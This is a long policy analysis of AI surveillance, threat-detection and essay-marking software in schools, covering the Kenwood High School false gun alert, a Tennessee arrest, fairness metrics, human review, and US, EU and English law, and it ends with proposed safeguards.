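The gaps are large and all in the same direction, but they don't show that schools treat the same alert differently. The teachers were asked about any pupil at their school, not only those with disabilities. Teachers of pupils with disabilities were also more likely than other teachers to be responsible for responding to mental health alerts (43 per cent against 27 per cent), so they may hear about more of them. Among parents of pupils with disabilities, 70 per cent said that the benefits of monitoring outweigh the privacy concerns, against 60 per cent of other parents.

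Some of the extra contact between LGBTQ pupils and counsellors may be justified. The Hechinger Report notes that these pupils are more likely than their classmates to have depression and suicidal thoughts. This higher risk doesn't explain the gap in police contact. The police figures are so high, even for other pupils, that some respondents were probably thinking of classmates as well as themselves. The samples are also small. In the center's larger 2025 survey, 236 pupils identified as LGBTQ, so a figure of 30 per cent for that group has a margin of error of about six points either way.

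In the same 2022 research, 29 per cent of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. One outing can account for many of these answers, because everyone who knows the pupil could say yes. In the Vancouver records, alerts potentially outed at least six pupils, about 0.3 per cent of those with alerts in a year, though this leaves out pupils whose writing hinted less plainly that they were LGBTQ. Neither figure gives the share of LGBTQ pupils whom monitoring has outed. The harm to an outed pupil depends on who finds out, and only 47 per cent of LGBTQ pupils thought that schools should tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63 per cent of others.

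In the 2025 survey, 17 per cent of teachers said that their school or district had shared information such as grades, attendance and discipline records with immigration enforcement. A disciplinary record that began with a false alert could therefore harm an immigrant pupil far more than a classmate.

Researchers could test whether principals respond unequally to the same alert by sending them invented alerts that differ only in the pupil's name or disability and asking what they would do. Nobody seems to have tried this with monitoring alerts. Quinn found that teachers marked a Black child's work lower under vague standards, which suggests that the test would be worth doing and that written rules for each kind of alert might narrow any gap.

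### What the inspector's finding on the Kenwood alert can establish

Police handcuffed a Black 16-year-old at Kenwood High School after Omnilert, a gun-detection system, flagged him for a possible gun. The case led Maryland's inspector general for education to investigate complaints that the system targeted disadvantaged pupils and pupils of colour. In November 2025 the office concluded that the system "did not show any bias", The Baltimore Banner reported. The office said the software takes no account of race or gender, and had reacted to the position and angle of the boy's hand as he held something near his hip or pocket. The company's spokesperson instead blamed lighting and other problems with the image for making his bag of crisps look like a gun.

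The finding is good evidence that the software doesn't use race as a reason to suspect somebody, which would be the crudest kind of bias. It can't show that the system is equally accurate for everyone. Software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example if it was trained on few pictures of them in poor light. A single alert can't reveal such a difference, which would appear only as a higher error rate over many alerts.

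Lamont Davis, the boy's grandfather, still believes that race played a part. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he says the software would raise a false alarm about a Black person walking a dog on school grounds, but not about a white woman doing so. The district could test that by filming people with different skin tones carrying the same objects in the same places and light, and counting the alerts. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, so the district could also compare false alerts across schools, adjusting for the number of cameras and pupils at each.

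Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boy and his teammates had been white. Testing the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns whether people respond unequally to different pupils.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

A district that measured all its errors by group would still have to decide what counts as equal. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 pupils, its software catches 80 per cent of those at risk and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Group A has 100 pupils at risk, and group B has 20.

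| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless, flagged | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 80 of 125 = 64% | 16 of 65 = 25% |

A harmless pupil has the same chance of a false alert in either group. But an alert about a pupil in group B is much more likely to be false, simply because fewer pupils there are at risk. The general relation is

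false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision].

Unless the software never raises a false alert, two groups with different base rates cannot have the same sensitivity, precision and false positive rate. To reach 64 per cent precision in group B while still catching 16 pupils, the software could wrongly flag only 9 of the 980 harmless ones. The district could instead equalise precision and false positive rates by letting sensitivity differ. If the software caught only 15 of the 100 pupils at risk in group A, precision there would drop to 25 per cent, the same as in group B, but it would miss the other 85.

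The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this relation in 2017, during a dispute over a risk score that American courts use for defendants. Critics had shown that the score's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for White ones, and its defenders replied, also correctly, that its precision was about the same for both groups.

Which measure matters more depends on what follows an alert. It seems right to insist on equal false positive rates if an alert brings a police officer, but a district might put equal sensitivity first if it brings an offer of counselling. A counsellor deciding how seriously to take an alert needs to know the precision of alerts, and would be wrong to assume that it is the same for every group.

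The base rates may be unreliable. If staff are quicker to treat one group's messages as real threats, the district's records will show more real threats in that group. Software that matched those records perfectly would look equally precise for every group while reproducing the staff's prejudice.

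## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Both sides in these disputes count on people to catch the software's mistakes. Monitoring companies advertise their human reviewers, Turnitin tells teachers not to act on its score alone, and New Jersey's largest teachers' union wants a person to check the work of any pupil who fails. People stop many false alerts. But in the best-documented failure, at a Maryland high school, armed police came even though reviewers had caught the mistake within two minutes.

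### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools has used Omnilert, which searches security-camera images for guns, in all its schools since spring 2024. According to the district's *Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its central safety department review each alert. If they validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff get the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes".

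On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home from football practice. They were eating Doritos that their coach had given them.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent out an alert about a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety official from the police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
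| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's inspector general for education looked into why the principal acted on a cancelled alert. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal reported noticing it only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

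The principal had no authority to validate an alert, and the district expected administrators to take any concern to its safety staff. But a principal could still call a police officer directly. The safety staff could cancel an alert but not a police response. The inspector general found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR reported.

The doubt about the alert also disappeared as people passed it on. At 7:04 it was an image awaiting review, and by 7:23 officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and Omnilert says that all of them also received the cancellation. If so, ten people in the police department had been told the alert was cancelled, but the officers it sent did not know.

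### The pupils' account

In November 2026 Allen and his friends sued the county, the school board, several officials and Omnilert. According to their complaint, police were at the school by 7:21, two minutes earlier than in the district's account (Raw Story, *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn*, 2026). At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the complaint as reported in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026). One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

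These are allegations, and the police and the district have declined to comment. But body camera footage shows officers approaching with guns drawn and handcuffing the pupils, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). Allen said he had wondered, "am I gonna die".

The complaint also reproduces a text that the principal sent to staff afterwards. It said that the school's officer "had patrol car roll through" and that the object was a bag of chips, and four laughing emojis followed. The principal had set off the response, and if they really thought that a single patrol car had driven past, they had little idea how large it was.

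The complaint says that the principal took no steps to check whether the alert was still active, but the principal told the inspector general about trying to contact the safety staff. Both accounts could be true if that attempt came after the call to the school's officer.

According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group representing the pupils, Omnilert's own reviewers also saw the image and missed the error. The company has apologised to the pupils but defends the design. It says it sends anything that could be a gun to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", and that the quick cancellation "is exactly why human review matters".

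Omnilert is right that the school's safety staff did their job. Setting a low threshold and having people discard the false alerts is a sensible way to look for something as rare and dangerous as a gun, but it is safe only if the reviewers' verdict determines what happens next. If the company's own reviewers forward anything that might be a gun, they can't screen out many false alerts.

### Who was at fault

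The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group in Maryland, wanted the district to hold the principal accountable, including by dismissal if warranted. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that when something very bad happens "you have multiple failure points". Jones's view fits the timeline better. The principal's mistake would probably have had no consequences if the school's officer, the precinct or the dispatcher had been able to see that the alert was no longer active.

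The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before it turned on Omnilert, but it produced no attendance logs, so investigators couldn't confirm this. They found only a few meetings about the system and no individual training. The district promised retraining, and by late November 2025 it said it had retrained all its administrators.

Training reduces mistakes, but a tired principal reading a small phone may still make one. The inspector general also recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and that the district review how many people get alerts. Suppose each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of missing any given cancellation and calling the police. Over 2,000 cancelled alerts, 15 recipients would cause about three needless police responses, and three recipients would cause about 0.6. But with fewer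 recipients, fewer people could object if the safety staff cancelled an alert about a real gun.

The pupils' lawyers propose a change that avoids this trade-off. They want cancellations to go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anybody, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Anyone who still thought the gun was real could override a cancellation only if the designated reviewers agreed. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district had a protocol and its safety staff followed it, but the protocol didn't cover what would happen if somebody else called the police.

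### The Tennessee arrest

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat linked to her school email. Classmates had been teasing her about her tan that day, and she was replying to a friend who had asked about her plans. Police arrested her before the morning was over. According to Lurye's account of the family's lawsuit, police interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. The court ordered house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

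Gaggle says its reviewers read everything its software flags, so somebody at the company probably saw the message before the school did. That reviewer had never met the girl and may not have known about the teasing. Out of context, the message is a threat to kill people on a particular day, and it was reasonable to pass it on. Her teachers and friends could have explained the context in a few minutes.

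Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. A principal who suspects that a message is a joke normally wants to ask a few questions first, but "immediately" leaves little time for that. Officials also risk breaking the law if they wait, but not if they report a joke. The girl's message did not mention a school, so someone still had to decide that the law applied, but the law made that decision much easier.

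Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that the school system had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a police matter. A company can't promise that in a state where the law requires certain messages to be reported straight to the police. The police and a court reviewed the girl's case after the school did, and each made her punishment heavier.

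Some alerts apparently don't go through a school. Lurye describes a teenager in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her on school grounds within hours.

### Why reviewers accept false alerts and miss real ones

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result even when other evidence contradicts it. The principal at Kenwood had an enlarged image of the boy's hand and still reported the alert. That may have been automation bias, since someone who has just read "possible gun" is more likely to see one. It may also have been ordinary caution, since a principal who ignored a real gun would be severely blamed, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

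Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, is a stark example, though it did not involve AI. The school had 47 lockdowns or similar events, about three a week, between February 2022 and 24 May, when a gunman killed 21 people there. According to ASIS International's *Systemic failures investigation reveals shortcomings of Uvalde school shooting response*, 90 per cent of these events concerned "bailouts", in which people flee on foot from a vehicle that police are chasing.

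A committee of the Texas legislature found that alerts at the Uvalde school had become so frequent that some staff may not have realised the danger when the attack came, Education Week (2022) reported. Bruggeman (2022), in *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*, notes that the digital alert system was only a few months old. The Wi-Fi was also poor, and some teachers had their phones switched off. Most of the earlier alerts had been true, since police really were chasing somebody nearby, which suggests that even accurate alerts can wear people down if they almost never require action.

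Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, so a long record of correct cancellations doesn't show that reviewers are still checking the alerts. A district could test this by occasionally having an employee walk past a camera with a replica gun, when the building is empty and the police know about the test, and counting how often the reviewers validate the alert.

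Human reviewers can't check alerts properly when there are too many of them. Nobody in New Franklin, the small Missouri district that uses Bark, can have read more than a fraction of its hundreds of thousands of alerts with care.

### Teachers who see the software's mark first

A teacher checking a machine's mark is in a similar position to someone reviewing an alert, but has even more reason to accept the machine's judgement. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites an estimate that marking and feedback take up 40 per cent of teaching time. A teacher who rereads every essay closely before confirming the software's mark saves hardly any of that time.

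The same study compared an instructor's marks with an AI's, with a view to combining them. It did not treat the human marks as infallible, and cites earlier research that found teachers marked inconsistently before and after lunch. A suggested mark might therefore sometimes improve a teacher's judgement. But the level of agreement between the two sets of marks does not show how far a teacher's mark moves after she has seen the software's.

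The second question needs an experiment in which some teachers see a suggested mark and others mark the same essays without one. The size of the pull is then

pull = (average mark with the suggestion − average mark without it) ÷ (suggested mark − average mark without it).

Suppose teachers working alone give an essay an average of 3 out of 6. The software suggests 5, and teachers who see the suggestion give an average of 4. The suggestion's pull on the teachers is (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3), or 0.5. A pull of 0 would mean that teachers ignored the suggestion, and 1 that they copied it. The experiment has to include deliberately wrong suggestions, because moving towards a good suggestion isn't a mistake.

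Even a moderate pull toward the engine's marks can make the software look better than it is. In the invented table of 100 essays used earlier to explain quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the engine and the person differed by one point on 36 essays, and QWK was 0.83. If the person had seen the engine's marks first and adopted them on half of those 36, spread evenly across the table, QWK would have risen to 0.91 without any improvement in the engine. Of the 30 pupils whom the engine gave a 2, the person would have passed three instead of six.

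To find out how accurate its software is, a school has to compare the software's marks with marks from teachers who haven't seen its output, as Texas does with a random sample. A classroom teacher who doesn't have time to mark everything twice could mark one essay in ten before looking at the software's suggestion. Over a term, that would be enough to notice that the software was a point too harsh, but not to find which of the other essays it had marked wrongly.

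### Confident mistakes

Reviewers can correct only the errors they see. In Texas, grading software sends human reviewers the answers it is least confident about, where their review is most likely to help. This method, called confidence routing, can miss errors that the software makes with high confidence.

Suppose an engine marks 100,000 essays and sends the 25,000 with the lowest confidence to human reviewers. Its marks are wrong by two points or more on 2 per cent of those essays and 0.2 per cent of the rest. The reviewers correct 500 bad marks, but another 150 stand because nobody checks them. If reviewers also mark a random tenth of the remaining 75,000 essays, they should find about 15 of the 150. The state can use those 15 to estimate how many bad marks there are in total, but it can't identify the other 135 pupils with bad marks.

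Other ways of choosing essays for review would catch some of the errors. An engine that gives a zero to a pupil who usually gets a five has probably made a mistake, even if its confidence score is high, so a state could have people review any mark that differs sharply from the pupil's earlier ones. The Lowell teacher who queried the zero in Massachusetts made much the same comparison.

Monitoring software has a similar gap, because company reviewers and school staff see only what it flags. A child it misses doesn't know there was anything to appeal. False accusations are easier to find because the accused pupil knows they are false, but she may need evidence to prove it. In Lawrence, Kansas, some of the photography students Gaggle had flagged for nudity used copies of their pictures on their own devices to show that the alert was wrong. The originals had been deleted, so a pupil without a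 copy would not have had this evidence.

Appeals also depend on someone having the time and confidence to make them. When Texas districts challenge thousands of marks, staff choose which pupils' marks to challenge, and a child in a district that doesn't appeal has to rely on her parents. Appeals are still worth having, because they can catch mistakes that confidence routing and random samples miss. But they are a poor substitute for routine checks, since they leave finding errors to the people with the least power in the school.

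### Where review works

The Kenwood alert shows that human review can work as well as fail. Three people looked at the image and rejected it within two minutes, and the district's safety staff have rejected nearly all the other alerts. The staff are trained for the task, they see the image, and cancelling an alert normally ends the matter. The district also told Jones that Omnilert had sometimes captured information that helped to prevent harm, so the reviewers have presumably not dismissed every alert.

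School staff in Lawrence could also discard alerts, and after the false alarm over the photographs they changed Gaggle's settings to prevent similar ones. A reviewer who can only accept or reject individual alerts cannot stop the same false alarm from recurring.

Reviewers can also improve the software by recording why they rejected each alert. Reviewers in Baltimore County have cancelled thousands of alerts after judging that the images showed no dangerous weapon, and a company could train its software on those images. But if tired reviewers cancel alerts out of habit, the software will learn to overlook the weapons they missed.

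## Laws, lawsuits and lessons for automated oversight of people

Few laws set a standard for how accurate school software must be or who has to check its results. The European Union comes closest, but the main duties in its law do not apply until December 2027. England's exam regulator does not allow AI to mark exams alone. American law mostly governs what schools and companies do with pupils' data once they have it.

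### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes some other uses as high-risk, meaning they are legal but carry extra duties. The table shows how the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify common school uses.

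| Use in a school | Status |
|---|---|
| Inferring pupils' emotions | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Marking work that counts towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Placing a pupil in a course level or special education programme | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during exams | High-risk |
| Adaptive practice and feedback that does not feed into grades | Not high-risk |
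| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
| Watching corridors for bullying | Not high-risk, unless the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data |

A product's risk class can change depending on how it is used. For example, a program that comments on practice work is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to decide grades.

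Software that scans pupils' accounts does not appear among the examples. It probably falls outside the high-risk class, since it resembles the corridor system more than exam supervision. The emotion ban probably does not cover it either, because the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, and account monitoring uses text. AI-writing detectors presumably count as homework checks, which the Commission leaves out of the high-risk class because pupils do homework unsupervised and the software does not watch them live. That is a fair reading of a clause about tests, but a pupil wrongly accused over homework can suffer as much as one wrongly accused in an exam. The EU's general data-protection law still covers both kinds of software.

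A product stays in the high-risk class even if a human reviews its output, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement is one of the duties for products in that class. Minor supporting tasks are exempt, but one of the exemptions looks unwise. The draft exempts software that an exam supervisor uses to confirm or deny an existing suspicion of cheating, because the software only improves on work a person has done. A supervisor who already suspects a pupil is likely to accept the software's agreement too readily.

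Makers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, check their data for bias, declare how accurate the system is and design it so that a person can override it. Schools must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell pupils when such a system helps make decisions about them. A pupil can also ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For education, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market before then get a grace period. In the original Act, it lasted until their design changed significantly, with a final deadline of August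 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A scoring engine that a state buys in 2027 could therefore mark essays for some time before the duties apply to it.

### England's rule on AI marking

Ofqual does not let an exam board use AI as the only marker of a pupil's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements against set criteria. The rule also covers work that schools mark themselves for a qualification. Software alone marks most essays on New Jersey's state tests, which Ofqual's rule would not allow.

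Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work. Its reasons include bias and the lack of what it calls true semantic understanding. The most persuasive reason concerns appeals. Pupils in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, but a language model's explanation of its mark may not be the real reason for it. A human marker can also invent reasons afterwards, but a reviewer can at least question the marker.

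The rule guarantees that a person takes part, but a marker who only glances at the software's suggestion before approving it might satisfy the definition while adding almost nothing.

Ofqual updated its policy on artificial intelligence in July 2026, saying that its approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The industry wants to adopt AI faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that AI has a place in assessment and that the challenge now is to build the evidence and confidence to adopt it at scale.

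### American law and its gaps

The main American law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, limits what federally funded schools may disclose from a pupil's records. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) points out that it does not address how schools collect the information. The law also has wide exceptions. Schools can disclose records without consent in a health or safety emergency or to comply with a subpoena. They can also treat a monitoring company as a "school official" and give it access without asking parents, which *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) calls a loophole.

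The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, but a school can consent on the parent's behalf. The law does not protect teenagers, so it did not cover the 13-year-old girl arrested in Tennessee over a message in a school chat.

Companies and districts often cite the Children's Internet Protection Act as a reason to monitor students. The Act requires schools that receive certain federal funds to filter obscene material and monitor minors' online activity. But it also states that it does not require tracking the internet use of an identifiable child, which is what account monitoring does.

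Some states go further. California bars educational technology companies from selling pupils' information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles for purposes unrelated to school, and at least 20 states have passed similar laws. Minnesota's 2022 law restricts monitoring itself, barring schools and their suppliers from accessing the location, camera, microphone or browsing activity of a school-issued device except in cases such as an imminent threat or a duty under federal or state law. The protection this gives depends on how broadly courts read the exceptions. A company could argue that it has to scan everything to find imminent threats, and a district could argue that the federal filtering law requires it to monitor.

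None of the federal laws requires a company to measure how often its alerts are wrong. Hurkadli and Stewart doubt that federal enforcement will improve, because the government has closed, moved or redeployed parts of the Department of Education, including its student privacy office.

Pupils who object to monitoring tend to rely on the Constitution. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, a school search must be justified and reasonable in scope. Cai describes two later cases with different outcomes. In *State v. Gaul*, the court upheld scanning emails on a school's servers because pupils had received notice. In *R.S. v. Minnewaska*, the court recognised a pupil's right to privacy in personal social media messages. Monitoring the school account of a pupil who is at home outside school hours has something in common with both cases.

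### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils of the two public high schools in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their district in August 2025. They claim that scanning their files was an illegal search under the Fourth Amendment, and that seizing and reviewing the work of art and journalism pupils breached the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press. The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School newspaper, reported that the board had renewed its Gaggle contract in July 2024 despite a lawyer's letter demanding that it stop. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists, but the pupils allege that the district never honoured the exemption.

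In autumn 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a board vote. The district's lawyers then argued that part of the case should end because the Gaggle contract had ended. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports that the district admitted it had not told the public about the switch.

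The district also argues that pupils have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms, and that the federal filtering law permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it. It says it restricted nobody's speech, because the software only flagged and temporarily quarantined files, and pupils could use Microsoft 365, which the district also provides and does not monitor. The argument about Microsoft 365 helps the district on free speech but weakens its case for monitoring. A pupil in danger can write there without anyone noticing, and if the law required monitoring, the district would presumably have to monitor that platform too.

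In April 2026 the judge, Kathryn Vratil, ruled that changing suppliers did not end the case, because the district had "not ceased or altered" the behaviour. The search and free-speech claims could continue against the district, but not against the school board or two administrators, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. Vratil also dismissed graduated pupils' requests for a court order against the monitoring, because it no longer affected them. High school lasts four years, so in a slow case pupils may graduate and lose the right to seek such an order before the court decides.

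The pupils' clearest win so far concerns public records. In October 2025 student journalists asked the district for contracts, costs and messages about the change of supplier. The district estimated that the requests covered about 10,000 documents and would cost almost $13,000 to process, and by April it had produced nothing. Vratil found that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026).

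In June Judge Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. Superintendent Jeanice Swift had cited pupils' privacy, the size of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. But the law already allows an agency to redact private details and to claim that a request is too burdensome, and the district took months to give its reasons. Vratil called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July the judge awarded the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the newspaper's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The total is nearly nine times what the district said it would have cost to answer the requests.

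No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was constitutional. A jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027 and last eight to ten days. A verdict would not bind other districts, but a ruling on appeal could bind some of them. In a separate case, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, is suing the Grapevine-Colleyville district in Texas for records about its monitoring of pupils (Knight Institute, *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

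### Measure the errors, overall and by group

These laws leave most American schools free to act on software that nobody has tested on their pupils. State lawmakers or school boards could close much of that gap with seven requirements. The first is that schools publish the share of alerts that are correct, measured on a random sample, before relying on them. Families in Lawrence learned from reporters, rather than the district, that officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts.

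Measuring how many alerts are real would take a modest amount of work. During a trial period, counsellors would respond to every alert, while two people who work for neither the company nor the safety team would each judge whether the alerts in a random sample of 200 were real. If about a third were, the sample would estimate the true share to within about seven percentage points. At 20 minutes an alert, the two readers would need about 130 hours between them. Lawrence received enough alerts to do this in under two months. Polk County, Florida, which receives about 125 a year, would have to pool its results with other districts.

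Counsellors would keep helping children during a trial, though schools may object that it delays protection. Only responses that assume the alert is right, such as sending a police officer, would have to wait. Companies can more reasonably object that publishing precision alone favours software that raises few alerts and misses most children in danger. To find missed cases, it would be more practical to look back at pupils who later needed treatment, with their families' permission, than to read a sample of unflagged files. Real cases are so rare that the sample would probably contain none, and checking it would mean reading more private writing.

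Schools and companies should also measure errors separately for different groups of pupils, because an overall figure would have hidden the racial gaps in Wisconsin's dropout scores. This takes far more data than an overall figure does. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 33 per cent precision in one group and 25 per cent in another, a district would need roughly 460 judged alerts from each. Lawrence received about 1,200 alerts from all its pupils in ten months, so only a company with many customers would have enough to compare smaller groups.

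The serious objection to checking software for bias is privacy, since no school should compile a list of its gay pupils to do so. A school could test the software on invented messages instead. Where real data are essential, the EU's July amendment allows schools, as well as software makers, to process sensitive information to find bias, under strict safeguards.

An audit rule also fails if the people it covers decide whether it applies to them. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but employers judge for themselves whether their tools count. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Congress that researchers looked at 391 employers in the law's first five months and found audits from only 5 per cent (*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, 2026). Some of the others may not have used such software, but Givens cites evidence that far more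 than 5 per cent did. A state should therefore list the school products its rule covers.

### Keep alerts apart from punishment, and let one person cancel them

The Tennessee girl's arrest shows why schools should send a safety alert to a counsellor first and not use it as evidence in a disciplinary case. If a teacher or classmate independently reports the same threat, the school can act on that report. An AI-writing flag should likewise lead to a conversation about the pupil's drafts, and any penalty should be based on what the teacher learns from that conversation.

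This would let some real misconduct go unpunished, and a small school may have only the principal to do both jobs. Schools will also object that state reporting laws like Tennessee's can leave them little choice. Lawmakers would have to change those laws to give staff time to check the context, except when the danger may be imminent. That exception would need a tight definition to keep it from soon covering every alert.

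The alert about Taki Allen at Kenwood High School shows why one named person on duty should have clear power to cancel an alert and any response to it, including by police. Covering every hour of the week takes more than four full-time staff, so small districts would have to share a rota or switch off monitoring at night.

The objection to letting one person cancel an alert is that they can be wrong about a real gun. Anyone who sees a gun with their own eyes should still call the police, and anyone who disputes a cancellation should be able to ask the named person to look again. That person also needs protection from blame for reasonable decisions, or it will always be safer for them to let the alert stand. Training matters too, but the EU's July amendment weakened its general duty on organisations that use AI, which now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it but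 no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

### Tell pupils, and check decisions without being asked

The Lawrence district changed suppliers without telling anyone, and Durham's pilot took pupils by surprise. Before monitoring starts, a school should tell pupils and parents which accounts the software covers, during which hours, who reads the alerts and when the police get involved. It should tell them again whenever any of this changes or the school switches suppliers.

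A letter telling families about monitoring costs almost nothing, but the software may find less once pupils know about it. That is a reason to question whether monitoring is worthwhile, not to keep it secret, because secret monitoring tends to end in a news story or a court case. Notice can also weaken pupils' legal position, as it did in *State v. Gaul*, so lawmakers should not treat a letter as consent to unlimited monitoring.

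Appeals should be free, and they should happen automatically whenever a machine's mark decides something important. Texas should drop its $50 appeal fee and extend its automatic re-marking of near-miss essays from high school tests to every test where a mark near the cutoff has consequences.

If the $50 fee roughly reflects the cost of a rescoring, the 64,489 requests in 2026 cost about $3.2 million, a third of the $9.8 million that Texas said it saved in a year by using the engine. An automatic system might cost more or less, depending on how many pupils are near a line. A second reader is not necessarily right, as the appeal court pointed out when it dismissed the Texas districts' case, but that is an argument for a third reading when two marks disagree and the result depends on it. If states object that marks which can only rise will inflate results, they can allow for that by re-marking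 a random sample of essays on both sides of the line and publishing the difference, without lowering any child's mark.

For alerts and accusations, an automatic appeal means the school shows the pupil what the software flagged, keeps the original until the matter is settled and corrects the record if the flag was wrong. FERPA already lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask for corrections. In Lawrence, Gaggle deleted the photographs that pupils needed to defend themselves. Keeping flagged files creates a risk of leaks, as Vancouver found, so access to them should require a login from the start.

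### Set a date to stop

Wisconsin gave students dropout scores from 2012 to 2023, and the study of the scores' effects found no measurable gain in graduation. Every contract for such software should end on a fixed date unless the school board votes in public to renew it, using measures of success it chose before the software was switched on.

Suicides are too rare in any one district for it to prove that the software prevented one, as companies will point out. A district should instead judge the software on results it can count, such as how many alerts identified a child no adult knew was in danger, and how many of those children received care. A state could study the software's effect on deaths by choosing at random which districts get it first.

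A child might die after a school switches the software off, but the school could spend the money on something else that might save a child, such as a counsellor. Ending a contract also takes staff time, and the school loses any discount for signing a longer one.

### Oversight of adults

Employers use similar software to screen applicants and track workers' locations, keystrokes and apparent empathy on calls. Givens describes a researcher who answered an English-language video assessment in German and was still rated a 73 per cent personality match for the job. Automated essay marking can fail in the same way, giving scores that don't reflect the quality they are meant to measure.

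The requirements on measurement, notice, cancellation and appeal apply almost unchanged to workplaces, welfare offices and police forces, because low base rates produce false alerts whoever is being checked. Separating detection from punishment is harder to apply elsewhere, since a tax office, for example, looks for fraud in order to penalise it. A sensible rule there is that software may choose whom to investigate, but any penalty must rest on evidence that would be sufficient without the software's score. A set end date for the monitoring is easier to apply, since a tax office can count the money it recovers.

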